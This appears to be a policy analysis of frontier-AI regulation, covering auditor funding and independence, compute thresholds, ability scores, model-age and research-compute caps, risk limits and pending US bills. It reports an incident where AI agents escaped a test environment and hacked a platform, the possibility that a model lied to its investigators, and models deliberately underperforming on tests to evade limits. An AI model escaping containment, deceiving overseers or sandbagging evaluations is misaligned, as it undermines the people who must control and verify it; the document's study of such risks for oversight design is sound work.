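A mandatory test would need enough staff to carry it out. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require CAISI, the federal testing centre, to evaluate models before release. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead anyway. The institute points out that such a requirement constrains developers only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with testing. A ceiling would instead have to prohibit release until the test is finished. Any delay at the centre would then hold up the developer's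 release, so the government would have to fund the centre properly or delay models that are safe.

### Who pays and who sees the results

An auditor paid by the developer has a reason to keep the developer happy. Brundage and colleagues accept such payment at the lower assurance levels, with disclosure of financial ties and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. From AAL-3 upwards, they want someone other than the developer to pay.

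METR's investigation of OpenAI's agents shows how far practice is from that. In July, the agents had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The Next Web reports that the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. The investigators used much of that to have GPT-5.6 Sol read the records of about 1,200 agents. A version of the same model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote METR's report, called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

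The credits don't show that METR evaluated OpenAI leniently. But a regulator couldn't accept this arrangement for a ceiling, where the result decides whether the company may sell its model. A levy on all developers, paid into a common fund that assigns the auditors, would remove the direct tie between an auditor and the company it audits. The auditor could also use a competitor's model to read the transcripts, though a competitor has interests of its own.

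The pool of experts is small, and people move around within it. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California agency that receives incident reports under SB 53, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. Nothing suggests any of them acted improperly. A ban on such moves would leave auditors short of people who understand the models, so waiting periods are probably the most a regulator can ask for.

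Government testers also depend on developers. AISI can switch off developers' filters because it is, in its own words, a "trusted testing partner". It has still published some embarrassing findings, but developers could withdraw its access because it tests by invitation. A legal right of access, like the Commission's, protects a tester from that.

An evaluator's independence is of limited use if the results stay secret. The Commission confirmed that it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred and how many had affected the EU, but its spokesman declined to publish the numbers. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment of its AI research also kept information from outsiders. METR has wide access under its agreement with Anthropic for the four incidents. The agreement runs for at least eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets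 Anthropic's employees share confidential information.

Irregular keeps its CyScenarioBench tasks private because a developer that had seen them could train on them. A regulator could likewise keep the tasks private while publishing the limit, the budget, the number of attempts and the success rate, and have a second evaluator repeat part of the test. The regulator would also need the auditor's full report. Brundage and colleagues would give unredacted reports to company boards and executives, but to regulators only "in some cases". Under a capability ceiling, the company would then see more of the evidence than the regulator that has to rule on it.

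## Limits on compute, general ability or model age instead

An auditor can check a capability ceiling only once a model exists. By then the developer has paid for the training, and someone could steal the weights. A limit on something simpler might apply earlier and cost less to check. Researchers and legislators have proposed limits on the computation used in training, on a score for general ability, on the age of the models that help with AI research, on how a company divides its computers between kinds of work, and on the total risk it creates.

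| Limit on | Known before training? | Cheap to measure? | How closely it tracks danger | Main ways round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One task (capability ceiling) | No | Fairly for exploits, not for biological weapons | Closely, for that task | Low scores on purpose, retraining of open models |
| Training compute | Yes | Yes | Loosely | Better algorithms, more computation after training |
| General ability score | Roughly | Yes, with existing benchmarks | Well on average, badly for single tasks | Low scores on purpose |
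| Age of models used for AI research | Yes | The date is cheap to check, the use is not | Loosely | Hidden computers, other companies' models |
| Share of compute for AI research | Yes | Only with auditors inside the company | It tracks speed more than danger | Mislabelled or hidden work |
| Total risk | Only as a forecast | No | Directly, if the assessors are right | Pressure on the assessors |

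### The case for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the most suitable measure for identifying models that deserve scrutiny. Performing 10²⁵ operations would take about 1,000 Nvidia A100 chips a year at full rated speed.

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, because it knows how many chips it will use and for how long. A company that rents out the chips can check the figure without learning how the model works. Compute is also a rough indicator of ability, since models trained with more of it predict text better, and models that predict text better tend to be more capable. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold will usually end up with a weaker model if its algorithms stay the same, and this is roughly the regulator's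 aim.

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. A US executive order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to notify the government and share safety test results. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed duties on developers at the same threshold. None of the three bans models for exceeding its threshold.

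A fixed compute threshold covers more models over time. The compute used in large training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and at that rate the largest run goes from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations in about 20 months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts that the number of new models crossing a fixed threshold will rise each year. A threshold set at a tenth of the largest run so far would cover about 14 to 16 models a year until 2028. This would keep the regulator's workload steady, but a dangerous model would no longer be covered once competitors trained much bigger ones, even though it was no safer than before.

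### Why compute is a loose guide

Better algorithms reduce the compute that a given ability requires. In Anthropic's example of a normal year, the requirement falls to a third. At that rate, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in just over two years. A regulator could lower the compute threshold to keep up, but the lower threshold would also cover many harmless models.

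A model can also gain ability after training. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe how OpenAI released o1 shortly after the veto of SB 1047. OpenAI had trained o1 to reason before answering, so it did better the longer it computed. The much smaller o1-mini beat many leading models at programming and mathematics, although it almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, matched o1's reported performance after training with about 3.5 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly a third of the European threshold. Models in AISI's cybersecurity tests also completed longer tasks when they had bigger token budgets.

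Developers and regulators also disagree about which compute to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, because fine-tuning uses comparatively little compute and developers repeat it many times on the same model. Fine-tuning can still add a lot of ability, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, points out that training a model to reason often adds more ability per operation than other kinds of post-training. GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 share a base model, so their pretraining compute would be the same, even though GLM-5.3 was far better at developing exploits.

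Counting all compute also raises problems. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the total should include compute used for generating artificial training data, for the part of a failed run that the developer had to repeat, or for an experimental technique that did nothing. In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) warn that such ambiguities create loopholes, and want accounting rules that don't discourage developers from reducing risk. For example, a developer just under the threshold might skip some safety training if its compute counted toward the total.

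A general threshold does not cover small specialised models, such as the one that listed toxic molecules on an old laptop. Heim and Koessler leave such systems partly to other regulations. A ceiling on the task would apply to them whatever their size.

### Compute decides who is tested

The common compromise is to require developers to test any model above a compute threshold for dangerous abilities, then base further requirements on the results. Heim and Koessler call the threshold an "initial filter". They think a regulator may base precautions on compute alone, provided that the developer can drop them if they prove unnecessary.

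Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in 2024, defends compute thresholds as a filter mainly on cost. If developers released 1,000 models a year and a proper test cost $300,000, testing them all would cost $300 million, much of it paid by start-ups whose models could not plausibly help anyone build a weapon. Testing only the 15 largest would cost $4.5 million.

A capability ceiling fits easily into this scheme. Compute would determine which models have to attempt the exploit test, and a model that succeeded too often could not go on sale. A compute threshold would miss dangerous models below it, and such models have become more likely since 2024. Some versions of SB 1047 tried to fix this by also covering models about as capable as those above the threshold. Transformer called that clause "a bit of a fudge", because somebody has to measure a model's ability before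 deciding whether to test it. A cheap general benchmark could measure ability tolerably well, and only models that score highly would need the expensive tests.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would replace the filter with one based on the developer. The rules would apply to any company that spent more than a set amount each year on AI research or on computing. They compare this to the regulation of banks and insurers, whose products also change quickly. This approach avoids arguments about o1-mini, because the rules would cover every model OpenAI makes, including ones it never releases. The rules could also address problems that aren't tied to any one model, such as the theft of research secrets.

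Which developers a financial threshold covers depends on whether it measures revenue or spending. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that a draft federal bill covered only developers with more than $50 million in revenue. That rule would exempt a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale, but a rule based on spending would not. Neither measure limits the capabilities of a covered company's models.

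### A score for general ability

A regulator could measure a model's general ability directly, with one score that combines many benchmarks. Such a score is much easier to obtain than proof that the model cannot do a dangerous task, and it reflects improvements in algorithms and post-training, which a compute figure does not measure.

However, a limit on general ability is a poor substitute for a ceiling on one task. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 scored almost the same on Anthropic's index of general ability, although Mythos 5 was much better at building full exploits. An index limit of 161 would have forbidden both models, and a limit of 163 would have allowed both.

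Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that developers agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and hold to them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the i-th of N tokens a probability of pᵢ, then

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better, so the limit would be a minimum. Developers can forecast perplexity before training better than skill at a particular task, because the link between compute and prediction error is fairly regular.

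Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit but think other proposals are better. A company could make a very capable model look weak. Their deliberately silly example is a model that never produces the letter Z. It would have infinite perplexity but could still do nearly everything. Auditors would catch that, but a company might have honest reasons for subtler changes, such as dividing text into tokens differently.

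Pachocki acknowledges that the measure ignores progress outside pretraining. Larsen and colleagues suspect this omission is serious, because today's base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. They also worry about an "overhang", in which companies keep inventing and accumulating better algorithms that they can't use in a big training run. A company that later broke the agreement, or anyone who stole the algorithms, could then catch up very quickly.

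### Slowing AI research

In July 2026, over 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, according to IFP. Pacing means delaying when AI reaches a given level of ability. A week later, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, published four ways to do this, in order of difficulty, in *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group described them as tentative, the result of less than a week's work.

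The simplest limit is a temporary pause in AI development, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Lifland (2026) disagrees in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* and wants a pause as soon as possible to gain time for negotiations with China. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if American companies stopped, Chinese companies would take about a year to catch up.

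A milder version would require companies to use at least 70% of their computing for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making AI more capable. Auditors might struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so companies would have to publish the code and results from the safety share, with some exceptions. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be funding work that its competitors could use. Requiring too much publication could make the safety research less useful, since researchers would avoid experiments that reveal how the company's best models work. Lifland and colleagues would therefore start with a safety share of about 5% and raise it once the rules were working.

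The government would watch the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. Errors in a general score matter less here than they would in a legal limit on models. If the index is somewhat wrong, companies move at the wrong speed for a while, but nobody has to withdraw a product. Companies might still train models to score low on AI research. Lifland and colleagues expect auditors to catch this by fine-tuning the models on research tasks and having AI systems review the company's work.

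Setting the shares also means deciding who gives up computing for safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking it from customers with taking it from capability research. If full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, safety work using computing taken from customers, with most of the work done early, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. This weakens the case for a plan that gives customers most of the computing, but the result depends on how fast safety research reduces risk, which nobody knows.

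### Model age as a substitute for ability

The third proposal would let a company use a model to help with AI research only if the model finished training at least nine months earlier. In early December 2026, that would allow Opus 4.6 and rule out Opus 5.

Lifland and colleagues mention a version based on ability, which would bar models above a set score on the Epoch index from AI research, but call it more complicated than an age limit. A model's training date is on record, so checking it requires no elicitation, and a model can't fake it by failing a test. As models improve, an age limit also allows more capable ones without being revised, unlike a fixed ability limit. Lifland and colleagues think the United States could sustain a fixed ability limit alone only if it were fairly high, presumably because foreign competitors would otherwise overtake the country.

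The delay also means that the public would usually get a model before the company's own researchers could use it, which gives society time to react. The rule constrains companies only a little if AI research speeds up slowly, and more if it speeds up fast, so people who doubt the danger have less reason to object.

But a model's age isn't a measure of what it can do. The rule would let Opus 5 do AI research by the end of April 2027, regardless of what anyone had learned about it in the meantime. An old model can also become more useful with better tools or a larger token budget. It is also unclear how to date a model that has been trained further. GLM-5.3 could count as a model from August or as the June model with improvements. elifland and romeo discuss a variant that allows newer models if they are no more capable than those the company had some months ago. This would allow a harmless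 retrained model, but it requires the test of ability that the date was supposed to replace.

Auditors can easily check the date, but they also have to judge whether a task counts as AI research, which is hard to define. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, adds that a company could run a forbidden model on computers the auditors don't know about, or use a competitor's public model to do the work.

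Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) put these periods into the AI Futures Project's forecasting model. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays were this short because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Both are shorter than the year or two that Amodei has argued for gaining.

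By late November, elifland and romeo thought a cap on research compute was about as good as a limit on model age, or slightly better. Ideally, they would combine the two, because the cap slows progress immediately and the age limit matters more later.

### Accounting for a company's computers

A cap on research computing requires records of computing use that outsiders can trust. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, finds that limits on inputs are easy to measure but "fairly easy to game", and would combine them with safety standards and speed limits.

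In November, Dean and Larsen published a scheme for tracking how a company uses its chips. The company logs every job, with the user, the type of chip, the hours and, for research, the code and data. AI systems and people sort the jobs into those that make AI more capable and those that don't. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor checks them. In an invented example, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing before the slowdown and 20% after it, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. They say they are not very confident in any single detail.

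Dean and Larsen concede that the basic scheme isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would be under heavy pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even under such pressure. If that means 6% of a company's total computing, a company that reported 15% could be using 21%, two-fifths more than the cap allows. Under the August proposal, which leaves only 5% for capability research, the same error would let a company use more than twice its allowance.

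Each report would also describe about 30 projects from outside capability research, picked at random in proportion to the computing they use. If a tenth of that computing were mislabelled capability research, the chance that at least one such project appeared among the 30 would be

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 2% were mislabelled, the chance would fall to 45%. Someone would also have to work out what the project really was from the company's own description.

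These accounts describe how fast a company is trying to improve its models but contain nothing about exploits or pathogens. A company could keep to a 15% cap and still train a model that helps novices make weapons.

### A limit on total risk

Lifland and colleagues regard compute, age and general ability as imperfect proxies for risk. They would prefer to limit each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe to roughly 1% per month, though they consider this rule the hardest to carry out. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the risk in advance, and the government would use a weighted average of their estimates.

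They start from a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover at full speed, and think the United States could reduce it to about 40% while staying ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month for 18 months would together reach

1 − 0.99⁵⁴ ≈ 42%

If a slowdown stretched the dangerous period to 30 months, the same monthly limit would permit about 60% in total. A monthly limit therefore has to fall as the dangerous period gets longer, or be replaced by a limit on the total.

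Such a rule rewards anything that makes AI safer, including less efficient designs that people can monitor more easily. A company that caught a model misbehaving would have a reason to withdraw it, whereas a compute cap would only make the company continue more slowly. But no assessor can measure a 1% chance of an event that has never happened. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that companies would press the assessors for lower estimates, and that a government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Both would find it much harder to distort the result of an exploit test.

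### The bills in Congress

US legislators have taken up several of these ideas. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three federal proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would limit or approve | Who would test | Support |
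|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | The government could block dangerous models, but there would be no binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat |
| MONITOR Act | Advanced models would need approval before release | Independent verification organisations | Senator Adam Schiff, a Democrat |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Models would have to meet government standards, and the regulator could limit how fast abilities grow | Government evaluators inside the companies | Two Democratic representatives and one Republican |

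Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July with support from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). According to the Foundation for American Innovation, that version would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reports and risk disclosure for frontier models. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan says they are still talking.

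The MONITOR Act comes closest to a ceiling in form, because a developer could not release a model without approval. It would work as a ceiling if the regulator refused every model that could build exploits, but not if it approved those with good enough filters. The same choice would arise over the SAFE AI Act's safety standards, which would apply to models a company uses only internally as well as those it sells.

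The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. It would let CAISI, the federal testing centre, hold companies to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities or on inputs" to development. Those bounds could include a limit on a general index or a cap on research computing. Limits on inputs would be easier to enforce. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic was too uncertain to settle whether the rate of progress had doubled, so a company accused of doubling its rate could plausibly deny it.

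The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would start 18 months later. If training runs keep growing fourfold a year, the largest would be eight times as big by then.

None of the three proposals is law. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.
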